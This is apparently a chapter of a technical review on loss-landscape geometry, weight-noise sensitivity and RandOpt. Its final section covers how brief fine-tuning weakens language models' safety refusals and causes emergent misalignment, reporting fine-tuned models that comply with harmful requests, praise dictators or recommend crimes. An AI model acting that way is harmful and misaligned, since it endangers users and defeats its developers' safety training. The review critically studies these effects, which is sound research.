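### When do two runs share a basin?

Copies that answer differently haven't necessarily reached different basins. The usual test is the loss barrier, which for final weights w_A and w_B is

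max over α of [L((1 − α)w_A + αw_B) − (1 − α)L(w_A) − αL(w_B)],

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is zero, or too small to distinguish from noise, the two networks have *linear mode connectivity*. Researchers often say that such networks share a basin, using the word in its stricter sense.

Researchers test when training settles into a basin by training one network for k steps, copying it, and finishing training the copies on different random batches. If they copy it at the start, the straight path between the final networks often has a loss barrier. Beyond some value of k the barrier disappears, and *Model Merging* (2026) reports that this happens early in training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the shared phase can be short compared with the time needed to converge. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026)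 explains that networks without shared early training usually need their neurons reordered before a straight low-loss path exists between them. A curved low-loss path can exist even where the straight path has a barrier.

The most detailed evidence is in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes experiments from papers of 2022 and 2024. The earlier experiments used three small image classifiers and a network that reproduces an audio recording. Yunis made many copies of each network at different points in training, trained the copies separately, and tested random weighted averages of their final weights. When the copies were split off late enough, these averages almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest trained copy. The earliest split that gave this result often came before the training loss had halved.

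The distance between two final copies was of the same order as the distance each had travelled since the split. If the copies had barely moved apart, the result would mean little, because any smooth loss with positive curvature looks convex close to a minimum. Random displacements from the copies also almost always raised the loss. Yunis found no sign of the transition in the local curvature. The Hessian had small negative eigenvalues throughout training, and they did not change when the runs became committed.

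Yunis added random noise to most of the weights in four larger networks: an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. The noise was added after four passes through the data, when copies of these networks would normally stay connected, and training then ran to the end. The noise ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 times the length of the weight vector. As it increased, the barrier between the final networks grew and the linear connection disappeared. Even the weakest noise was 10,000 times larger, relative to the weights, than the perturbation Liu and colleagues used at step 2,000. A run whose answers change after a perturbation of 10⁻⁵ may therefore still be in its original basin.

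Yunis proposes an explanation based on the structure of the weight matrices. Each matrix is a sum of simple patterns with different strengths (its singular values), and the strongest patterns settle into their final directions early in training. Connected networks shared some of their strongest patterns, while unconnected ones didn't. Averaging two networks keeps a shared pattern at full strength but halves a pattern that only one of them has. Deleting the weaker half of the patterns had little effect on performance, so an average that preserves the strongest ones could still work well. Strong noise destroyed both the shared patterns and the connection, as expected if this explanation is right. But such noise also disrupts much else, so the experiment doesn't establish that losing the patterns caused the barrier.

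Fine-tuned copies of one language model stay only partly connected, even though they start from the same trained weights. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) studies models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original matrices and trains small low-rank additions to them. The barrier between these models rose with the length of fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35 even when they were badly overfitted. The paper takes this as a sign that they hadn't left the original basin. That is a generous reading, since an excess loss of 0.35 multiplies perplexity by about 1.4.

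Kwok and colleagues found that longer pre-training could make later fine-tuning less stable in OLMo, as it did in BERT. In their image classifiers, copies whose weights ended up further apart had larger loss barriers between them. In the fine-tuned language models, distance had little or no relation to barrier size, so it is a poor substitute for measuring the loss between two language models.

### Same basin, different answers

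The barrier depends only on the average loss over a particular dataset, which is why the two networks in the coin game have perfect linear mode connectivity even though they move in opposite directions when the coin is on the left.

Two connected networks can also disagree on their training data. For example, two classifiers might each score two training examples, with a positive score meaning a correct answer. Network A scores 3 on the first example and −1 on the second, while network B scores −1 and 3. Each gets a different example right, so they disagree on both. If the scores change linearly along the path between the two sets of weights, both scores are 1 at the midpoint and both answers are correct. The cross-entropy loss for a score s is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the average loss is 0.68 for each network and 0.31 at the midpoint.

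If the scores of any two networks change linearly along the path between them, the barrier must be zero, however much the networks disagree, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. Low barriers are therefore consistent with scores that change almost linearly between the endpoints, even if the two networks give different answers.

Yunis's measurements show that such disagreement occurs in practice. Among classifiers that didn't fit their training data perfectly, the share of training examples that every copy in a connected group got right was well below the accuracy of a typical copy. The share common to several groups was lower still. Part of this gap comes from requiring every copy to be right, since ten classifiers that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would all be right on only 35% of examples. But there would be no gap if the copies gave the same answers.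 The averaged weights were also more accurate than the trained copies, as in the two-example case.

Kwok and colleagues also found that hidden activations differed measurably even between image classifiers with no barrier between them. When they combined the outputs of an original classifier and its perturbed copy, the combination tended to be more accurate the more the two networks' hidden activations differed, although this didn't hold when they fine-tuned vision transformers.

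## What does random noise in the weights do to a language model?

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a tiny perturbation mattered because training continued after it. Other researchers have added much larger noise to finished language models and tested them straight away. Two groups reached seemingly opposite conclusions, one finding that longer training makes a model more fragile and the other that random noise often improves a large model on a particular task.

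### Noise does more damage after longer pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied how the length of pretraining, the first phase of training on general text, affects how well a model tolerates noise in its weights. They trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled in each layer to the spread of that layer's weights before training, so models of the same size received equally strong noise however long they had trained.

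The same noise raised perplexity on web text more in models with longer pretraining, an effect that Springer and colleagues call *progressive sensitivity*. Measuring perplexity rather than loss doesn't explain this effect. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the same rise in loss adds less perplexity to a model that starts with lower perplexity, as the longer-trained models did.

Longer pretraining always lowered perplexity when no noise was added. With noise, perplexity fell at first and then rose, because the damage from the noise grew with pretraining and eventually outweighed the improvement. Stronger noise made perplexity start rising earlier in pretraining. Springer and colleagues call it *catastrophic overtraining* when longer pretraining makes a model worse after a later change to its weights.

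They explain the turning point with a two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Suppose both matrices are k × k and the noise on each weight has variance σ². Training from small weights splits a pattern of strength s equally between the two matrices, giving a factor of √s in each. Noise in one matrix is then multiplied by √s in the other, which adds kσ²s to the average squared error. The same happens with the matrices exchanged, while learning the pattern removes an error of s². The noisy network's loss therefore changes by

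2kσ²s − s² = s(2kσ² − s).

Learning a pattern helps the noisy network only if the pattern's strength s is greater than 2kσ². With k = 100 and σ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. The network learns weak patterns last, so the final part of training raises its loss under noise.

In this theory, learning more patterns makes a network more fragile, and the fragility stops growing once the network has learned them all. Language models may differ. In Springer and colleagues' models, the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, measured by the trace of the Hessian, predicted how much small noise raised the loss, but larger noise raised it much more than predicted.

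### Does fine-tuning do the same?

Springer and colleagues found a similar pattern with fine-tuning, which, unlike random noise, moves the weights in directions that depend on the new data. They fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including school mathematics, Python code and film reviews. At a fixed learning rate, the weights moved about the same distance however long pretraining had lasted, but perplexity on web text rose more in the models pretrained for longer.

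A lower learning rate reduced this damage but could also limit what the model learned from the new data. Even when the researchers chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened web-text perplexity for four of the six datasets in their main comparison. For two of the six, it also worsened results on the new task.

In the best-known result, Springer and colleagues took six published checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance had dropped to about the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, although it was the best of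 the three before fine-tuning.

The evidence for this decline is weaker than it first appears. Only one of the six checkpoints came after 2.4 trillion tokens, so the decline rests on one late checkpoint from one pretraining run. Springer and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs per checkpoint and also saw a decline with a second instruction dataset, but both checks used the same pretraining run. The learning rate had also fallen between the last two checkpoints, as they acknowledge.

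They found no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That may be because it was trained on fewer tokens relative to its size, about 430 per weight at 3 trillion tokens, whereas OLMo-1B's decline began after about 2,400 per weight. If this ratio determines the turning point, the larger model would reach it only at around 17 trillion tokens, though nobody has tested this.

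The linear theory also covers fine-tuning, assuming that the new task has the same patterns with different strengths. If the network learned a pattern of strength s in pretraining, fine-tuning changes the strength to t and leaves an error of (t − s)² on the original task. If the network didn't learn the pattern in pretraining, it doesn't learn it in fine-tuning either, and the error is s². Learning the pattern in pretraining therefore increases the error only when t is more than twice s. Overtraining is inevitable in this model only when the two tasks differ that much, though Springer and colleagues call it inevitable.

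### Tokens or learning rates?

Longer pretraining usually ends with a lower learning rate, so the learning rate, rather than the number of tokens, may be making the model fragile. At the edge of stability, the sharpness limit is 2/h, where h is the learning rate, so lowering h raises the limit and training can enter sharper regions.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, 2026) looked for this effect in five language models with public checkpoints. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each weight and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. For noise this small, the change depends on a sum of curvatures, whereas the stability limit applies only to the largest curvature. In a model with 14 million weights, however, they found that the sum and the largest curvature rose and fell together during training.

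Two of the five models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If training on more tokens were enough to make a model fragile, both models should also have become more fragile during the constant phase.

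A direct test didn't confirm the explanation. Rofin and colleagues trained a SmolLM3 checkpoint for another 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the second half. Sensitivity was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that a change in the training data interfered, and they don't claim to have shown causation.

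The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation either. All of Springer and colleagues' small models finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more fragile. But a longer schedule also includes more steps at every low learning rate, so these runs don't separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of more steps at low learning rates.

The learning rate during fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at several learning rates. At equal training loss on the new data, models trained at lower rates kept more general ability, and their hidden activations changed less. These experiments measured general skills; the loss of safety training is a separate effect of fine-tuning.

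### Random changes that improve a model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked how often random noise makes a model better at a given task. They define *solution density* as

δ(m) = probability that s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m.

Here s is the model's score on the task, m is the required improvement, and ε is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight. For these measurements σ was 0.005.

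One study applied 500 random perturbations to each of several Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of the perturbed versions of the smallest model matched the original model's accuracy. For the largest model, 64% of the perturbed versions matched or exceeded the original's accuracy. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, this share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

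A share near 60% doesn't by itself show that there are many better models nearby. If noise changed a few answers at random, with as many gained as lost, slightly more than half of the perturbed models would match or beat the original. Most of the rise could therefore be due to larger models being harder to damage. Gan and Isola also found that the share of perturbations improving accuracy by at least 5% grew with model size. This is better evidence of useful variation, but less damage on average would also push more perturbations above a fixed threshold.

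They describe the improved models as specialists because a perturbation that helps with one task often harms another. To measure this, they ranked 500 perturbations on each of seven tasks and subtracted the average correlation between the tasks' rankings from 1. The result was higher for larger models. But random changes to answers would also produce unrelated rankings, and so a value near 1. In a small model, noise that damages every task would make the rankings agree, which would lower the value. The value could therefore rise with model size because noise does less general damage to larger models, even if the perturbations are no more specialised.

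To exploit the variation, Gan and Isola use a method called RandOpt. It works as follows.

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with different random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples from the task.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. On each new question, let the 50 copies answer and return the most common answer.

RandOpt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen2.5-3B from 79.8% to 87.1%, compared with about 83% for two standard reinforcement learning methods using the same amount of training computation. On a set of programming problems, however, the base version of OLMo-3-7B reached 40.5% with RandOpt and 58.5% with reinforcement learning. The comparison favours RandOpt because it runs 50 models per question, while the reinforcement learning figures come from one.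 A single Qwen2.5-3B trained on the group's answers kept part of the gain, scoring 84.3% on GSM8K.

Part of the improvement comes from formatting. The GSM8K instructions require the final answer to follow a particular marker, and a strict grader rejects correct answers without it. In a separate analysis of Qwen2.5-3B, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points by fixing the format and 12.3 by correcting wrong answers, and lost 0.7 on questions the original model had answered correctly. RandOpt scored 86.7%, so the original must have scored about 56% under strict grading, far below the 79.8% in the main results. The split describes a gain of about 31 points, and it is unclear how it applies to the 7-point gain in the main comparison.

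### Noise in the output scores works about as well

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced large gains from RandOpt and then asked whether those gains depended on changing the weights. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, adding noise to just one block recovered much of the improvement on Countdown, and adding it to a single component of the first block recovered at least 85% of it.

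They then left every weight unchanged. Each of their 1,000 variants has its own set of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. It adds these to the tokens' scores and always picks the token with the highest total. The numbers stay the same at every step and for every question, so each variant consistently favors some tokens over others. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt.

The table shows percentage accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. "Averaged weights" means one model made by averaging the perturbed weights. "Ordinary sampling" takes a vote among 50 answers that the unmodified model generates at random.

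| Task | Original | Noise in scores | Noise in weights | Ordinary sampling | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 91.9 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 63.3 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench (harder problems) | 38.0 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 73.2 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
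| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 65.2 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 31.9 |

The weight-noise column uses 5,000 variants, five times as many as the score-noise column. When Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 variants, they found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was better in three of the other six.

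Ordinary sampling does nearly as well on most tasks, so much of the gain comes from voting among varied answers. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for sampling with the same model on Countdown, compared with 92.1% here. Selection matters more when the original model is weak. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, ordinary sampling reached at most 34.3%, while selected weight perturbations reached 37.4%.

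Selection can also reward the wrong thing. On the chemistry task, the same small model scored 24.9% with weight noise, far more than with ordinary sampling, but it did so by choosing the most common reaction type for 76% of the test questions, and always choosing that type would have scored 31.9%.

These results leave little support for the idea that RandOpt's gains come from hidden specialists that reason in different ways. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the token scores is itself a weight change, equivalent to giving the last layer a bias for each token and adding noise only to those biases. So useful variants still exist near the original model, but some of them differ from it only in making certain tokens more or less likely.

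The reply also doesn't fully explain the density measurements, which used stronger noise. Dufour and colleagues argue that weak weight noise acts mainly through a linear change in the output scores. This approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the top token at σ = 0.001, but only 75.9% at 0.002, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where the approximation would miss most of the changes if their models behaved similarly.

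A much smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that weight noise can do more than make some outputs more likely. They trained a network to continue several kinds of curve, including straight lines and sine waves, and then added noise to its weights. The noisy networks continued the same starting segment in many ways, which resembled the kinds of curve in the training data. A network trained only on straight lines continued a line almost perfectly, and adding noise produced little variety in its continuations. It is still unknown whether varied training data has the same effect in language models.

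### Do the two findings conflict?

Noise can lower average performance and still produce many improvements on a single task. Suppose it lowers accuracy by 2 points on average, and the effects of individual perturbations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 25% of perturbations then improve the task, and the best of 5,000 improves it by about 9 points. If longer pretraining doubles the average damage to 4 points, 9% still improve the task, and the best improves it by about 7. Springer and colleagues measured average damage, whereas RandOpt selects from the upper end of the distribution.

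Pretraining loss also averages over many kinds of text, so improvements on some can cancel declines on others, as they did in the small model of Liu and colleagues. Gan and Isola similarly argue that the average loss can stay flat while performance on individual tasks changes a lot.

The two groups also studied very different models. Springer and colleagues added noise to models with at most 90 million weights and varied how long the models were trained. Gan and Isola varied the number of weights, starting at 500 million, and tested one finished model at each size. Their results agree for small models, since no perturbed version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model matched its original accuracy on GSM8K. The 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no overtraining, which is consistent with the finding that larger models tolerate noise better.

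The strengths of the noise are hard to compare because Springer and colleagues scaled it to each layer's initial weights, while Gan and Isola used one value of σ for every weight. At σ = 0.005, the noise moves a model with 500 million weights a total distance of about 110, and one with 32 billion weights about 890. The larger model moved eight times as far but degraded less. However, sensitivity to noise also depends on how large the weights are, as the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network showed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

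Even for a single model, the conclusion can depend on the noise level σ. Noise of 0.005 always lowered the smallest Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on GSM8K, but RandOpt, with noise of 0.001 to 0.003, raised it from 39.9% to 54.1%. RandOpt's selection and voting account for some of that difference.

The findings would conflict only if they implied different predictions for the same model. Gan and Isola say solution density grows with the scale of pretraining, but they didn't vary the number of tokens while holding model size fixed. Progressive sensitivity suggests density should eventually fall as the number of tokens grows, unless the spread of results on individual tasks grows fast enough to compensate.

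An experiment on one large model could settle this. Researchers would save checkpoints during a long phase of pretraining at a constant learning rate. They would then train two copies of each checkpoint for the same number of extra tokens, one at the same rate and the other while lowering the rate to zero. Finally, they would add the same set of random perturbations to every copy, at several strengths, and measure the pretraining loss and the accuracy on each task. Comparing the copies would separate the effect of the number of training tokens from that of the learning rate.

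Scoring each perturbation on two separate halves of a task's questions would help tell specialists from lucky perturbations. If noise changes 20 of 200 answers at random, the best of 5,000 perturbations will appear to gain about 8 percentage points by luck, but that gain won't carry over to the other half. A real specialist would do well on both. Repeating the test with noise in the output scores instead of the weights, strong enough to change as many tokens, would show whether any remaining specialists depend on more than token preferences.

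## Why can brief fine-tuning change behaviour far beyond its data?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and other people then fine-tune those models on their own data. Fine-tuning on harmless material, such as school mathematics, can weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Either side effect can appear within a few dozen training steps.

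### Why a small update ought to be safe

Suppose a model's refusals depend on only d directions in a space of n weights. On average, a random update has a fraction d/n of its squared length in those directions. With three billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, that fraction is one in 30 million, so a random update should have almost no effect on the refusals.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine why this calculation fails in practice. (The first author is Max Springer, not the Springer of the overtraining study.) One reason is that fine-tuning updates aren't random. They also argue that an update can start at right angles to every sensitive direction and still turn towards them.

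### How the path bends

They measure safety loss by how far the model's output probabilities on safety prompts have moved from the original model's. This KL divergence is zero at the start and never negative, so for a small displacement δ it is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for the safety data. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the sensitive directions.

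Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and H the Hessian of that loss. After a short time t, continuous gradient descent has moved the weights by

−tg + ½t²Hg,

plus terms of order t³. The first term is the initial direction. The second arises because the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component along the sensitive directions, Hg may have one.

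Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its safety loss is 50y², which depends only on y. Suppose also that training starts at the origin, where the fine-tuning loss is approximately −x + xy. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so gradient descent at first raises only x. Once x is positive, the gradient's y-component is also positive, so y starts to fall. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2, which makes the safety loss about 12.5t⁴. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the safety loss by about 16, from 0.00125 at t = 0.1 to 0.02 at t = 0.2.

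The general theorem has three conditions, which Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. The component of g along the sensitive directions is no longer than ε.
3. The component of Hg along them, weighted by the square root of F, has a length of at least γ.

The displacement along the sensitive directions, with the same weighting, is then at least γt²/2, minus a term proportional to εt and another of order t³. Half the square of the leading term is γ²t⁴/8, which is again 12.5t⁴ in the example, where γ is 10. The proof also assumes that the functions are smooth and that the model initially matches the intended safety behaviour exactly, though an appendix relaxes the second assumption.

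### Where the theorem stops

The step from t² to t⁴ has a gap. The formula ½δᵀFδ leaves out terms of order δ³. Because δ grows like t, these terms reduce the lower bound by an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the bound can be negative.

The conclusion can fail even when all three conditions hold. Suppose the safety loss in the example is instead 50(y + x²/2)². F is unchanged at the origin, so the conditions still hold. But the valley floor now curves, and the descent path follows it so closely that the safety loss grows only like t⁸. Similarly, with the splitting lemma, holding the stiff variable fixed gave the wrong growth rate. Springer and colleagues treat sensitive directions that rotate along the path in an appendix, but their argument then requires the bending to be stronger than the effect of the rotation, and they measured neither.

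Real fine-tuning may also break the second condition. If g has a component along the sensitive directions from the start, the displacement grows like t and the safety loss like t², even without bending. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured something close to this in a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, by comparing the first training step with the direction that most quickly raises the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The cosine between them was 0.019 for a step on insecure code and 0.023 for a step on harmless chat. Both are small, but thousands of times larger than the random step's 0.000003.

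γ determines whether such an overlap matters more than the bending. In the example, a starting component of 0.02 along y would outweigh the bending only until t = 0.04. Springer and colleagues say the necessary curvature calculation takes too much computation to be practical, but we can approximate Hg by taking the gradient at the start and again after a tiny step along g, then dividing the difference by the size of the step. Saving the weights often during early fine-tuning would give a more direct test, since the displacement along the sensitive directions should grow like t if the overlap dominates and like t² if the bending does.

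Their experiments tested other parts of the theory. For each weight matrix, they compressed the weights to 4,096 numbers and then estimated F from 100 safe answers. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the first condition requires. But by their definition each answer adds one gradient to the estimate, so at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues could have been nonzero.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, δᵀFδ, from each run's weight change. The score was mostly higher for the datasets that did more harm when they trained all the weights, but it had no clear relation to harm when they trained only LoRA's low-rank additions. Calculating the score requires the finished model's weights, so it can't give the advance warning that the paper describes. A high score also doesn't show whether the weights moved towards the sensitive directions from the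 start or turned towards them during training.

The harm varied between models and training methods more than the paper's word "inevitable" suggests. Training all the weights on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42, on a scale from 1 to 5. The same training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 1.11 to 1.38. Training Llama on these problems with LoRA did not raise its score, which was 1.10 afterwards.

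### Late layers and conflicting gradients

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, locate the damage in the network's last layers. In their account, a fine-tuned model still detects a harmful request, but these layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training until it complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark. After they trained all its weights on 100 ordinary instructions, it complied with 60% to 86% of them, depending on how much extra safety training it had received. Although brief, this fine-tuning also lowered the 86% version's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam from 66% to 52%. When they fine-tuned the same version with LoRA instead of training all its weights, it complied with 24.5% of the harmful requests.

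Part of their evidence is about curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix. The extra safety training lowered this eigenvalue about a hundredfold across most of the network. Fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's output matrix, where the equivalent eigenvalue for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. In the middle layers, the safety eigenvalue fell. Safety curvature can therefore be concentrated in a few directions, as Springer and colleagues found, without being large in a well-aligned model.

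The rise may be as much a result of the lost refusals as a cause. Guo and colleagues built their matrix from gradients on a fixed set of refusals, and those gradients grow when refusals become less likely. Suppose a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies. For the difference between the scores of these two options, their estimate is (1 − p)², while the true Fisher information is p(1 − p). If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the estimate rises 2,500-fold, but the true value rises only 25-fold. This effect can't explain why the middle layers became flatter, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

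They also copied hidden states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one as it began its answer. Replacing the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the gap between the scores for refusing and complying. This is only weak evidence about which layers had changed, because only a rescaling and one matrix lie between that state and the token scores, so copying it transfers nearly everything the aligned model computed. Copying states from earlier layers is more informative. The effect was weaker and grew with depth, which suggests that late computation matters.

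The best evidence that the recognition survives is how easily refusals return. Ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance back to zero. Starting each answer with a fixed apology, without any training, cut compliance from 86% to 35% in one version and from 60% to 2% in another.

An older explanation is that a minority of harmless-looking examples have conflicting gradients, which push the weights against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least, according to two published ranking methods. Compliance still reached 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Conflict therefore affects how bad the damage is, but the damage can occur without strongly conflicting examples. The result doesn't show that bending causes the damage, since even the lowest-ranked examples may have overlapped somewhat with the sensitive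 directions.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

As Nadaf recounts, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. The apparent intent behind the code, as well as the code itself, therefore affected what the model learned.

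Open models show the effect less reliably. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then scored each model's completions of 240 neutral sentences. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, scored significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code with both random seeds. Three others were worse with one seed.

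Misalignment also appeared late in fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the insecure-code model had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, by the last saved checkpoint at which it was not yet significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. They conclude that the cause is overtraining, meaning too much fine-tuning rather than too much pretraining, and recommend stopping early. Lowering the learning rate also helped. In GPT-4o, a rate about 33 times lower removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

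Part of this delay could arise because small amounts of damage are hard to detect. If the damage grew like t⁴, it would have reached only 6% of its final size halfway through training, and a test with a few hundred answers could easily miss it. The last safe checkpoint also varied from step 8 to step 36 of 40. For the 235-billion-weight model, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed critical point in training.

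A better solution may still exist, in which the model learns the narrow task and nothing else. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach one by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice. They looked for runs that had both a lower training loss than another run and clearly better behaviour on other questions. The apparent differences shrank as they tested more questions. In most of their experiments with other models and datasets, misalignment rose roughly in step with the fall in the logarithm of the training loss. They acknowledge that their runs may have ended in one minimum or in several that all cause misalignment.

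According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2026 study by Soligo and co-workers found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. This would help explain why ordinary fine-tuning reaches the broad solution. But stability isn't the same as a low learning coefficient, as the two-weight network showed.

### Does the learned direction turn suddenly?

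Two studies from 2025, both summarised in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), looked for a sharp transition during this kind of training. In the first, Turner and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters, which change a weight matrix by adding the product of two vectors. They reported that the direction responsible for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps, with a matching change in behaviour.

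In the second, Arnold and Lörch described changes in the model's behaviour using several order parameters. In physics, an order parameter is a number that distinguishes one phase from another. Theirs correspond to plain-English descriptions. Behaviour shifted well after the gradient's length peaked, so they treat that peak as an early warning. Schreiber and Goldstein add that changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour in that study, and that alignment deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

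Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated Turner's test on a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. At each training step they took two vectors from the adapter's current weights, one to its weights five steps earlier and one to its weights five steps later. The cosine of the angle between them is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they double back. The cosine spiked near step 200 in the first round of training on bad advice. In later rounds it had many peaks and troughs but no such spike, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

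Rao and colleagues conclude that the spike doesn't predict misalignment. Their comparison is weaker than it could be, because the spike comes from the rank-1 adapter and the misalignment scores they cite alongside it come from a run with larger adapters. Noise also affects the test. If successive movements are random and independent, the cosine averages about 0, so a rise from −1 may only mean that steady movement has become random.

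A sudden turn might also come from the adapter itself. The adapter adds the matrix baᵀ to the frozen weights, where b and a are its two vectors. Training usually starts with b at zero and random values in a. The gradient for a scales with b, so at first only b moves, and a can turn quickly only after b has grown. Comparing the full matrix baᵀ across steps, rather than the two vectors separately, would show how much of the turn changes what the model computes.

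### Blocking the change in activations and in weights

Nadaf tested a possible cause by intervening during training. Nadaf first looked for directions in the model's hidden activations that represent what kind of speaker is talking. To find them, Nadaf ran the same answers through the unmodified model after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and again after one describing a careful speaker, then took the main differences in the activations as these directions. The directions found in four unrelated subjects overlapped about 650 times more than random ones would.

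| Treatment during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Narrow task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Remove the persona directions from the activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Remove the same number of random directions | 27.5% | not given |
| Remove the persona directions from the weight gradients | 26.6% (26.7% without removal) | 0.819 |

Blocking the directions in the activations prevented the misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. That failure follows partly from how Nadaf scored the narrow task, which was to give bad advice. The task score came from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment figure, so anything that makes all answers well aligned drives the task score to zero. Nadaf therefore doesn't claim to have separated a tendency to misbehave from the ability to portray a bad character.

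Blocking the same directions in the weight gradients did almost nothing. The two treatments aren't quite comparable, because the activation runs trained seven types of matrix and the weight runs only two. Even so, there is a simple reason to expect the difference. If a layer computes h = Wz, a small change in training changes its output by

ΔW·z + W·Δz.

Blocking the gradient removes the persona component from only the first term. Earlier layers can still change z, and the old weights W then carry that change into the persona directions. Similarly, in the two-weight network, freezing b doesn't keep the output abx constant, because a can still change.

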